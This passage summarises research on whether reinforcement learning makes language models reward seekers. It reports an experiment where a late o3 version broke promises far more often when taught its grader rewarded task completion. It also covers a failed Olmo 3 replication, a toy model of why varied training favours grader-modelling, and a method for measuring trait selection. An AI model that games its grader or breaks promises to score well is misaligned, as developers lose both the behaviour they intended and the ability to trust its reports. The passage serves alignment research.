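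The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend in the average of 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between them. When they gave the models contrasting beliefs about two authorities other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed little during training.

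The two copies differed only in what the documents had taught them, so the experiment tests the cause. The result fits the warning that developers may not get what they want, but it is nearly the opposite of the human case. People know what fitness is and mostly ignore it, while the late version of o3 acted on what it had been taught its grader rewarded. The third step of the argument from evolution is ambiguous here, because X could be either the score that training uses or what the developers intended. Developers can fail to get what they intended from an agent that ignores the score or from one that pursues only the score, and the comparison with contraception prepares people only for the first.

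In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3, using versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the same effect.

One possible explanation is that some training is more varied. Højmark and colleagues point out that working out what the grader will reward scores well in many environments. Suppose this strategy starts out a hundredth as common as a habit that works in only one kind of task, and each rewarded use makes either of them 10 per cent more common. After 100 rewarded rounds on a single kind of task, both have grown equally, so the strategy is still a hundredth as common. But if the rounds are divided equally between ten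 kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit grows for only ten rounds while the strategy grows for all 100. The strategy ends up about 53 times as common as any one habit.

*Physics of RL* develops this hypothesis with a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Real training might differ because habits learned for one task often help with others, which would reduce the advantage of reward-seeking as a general strategy.

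Teun van der Weij and colleagues want to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They have tested it on several training set-ups. If a misaligned trait is spreading, developers could use such measurements to find and change the part of the training responsible.
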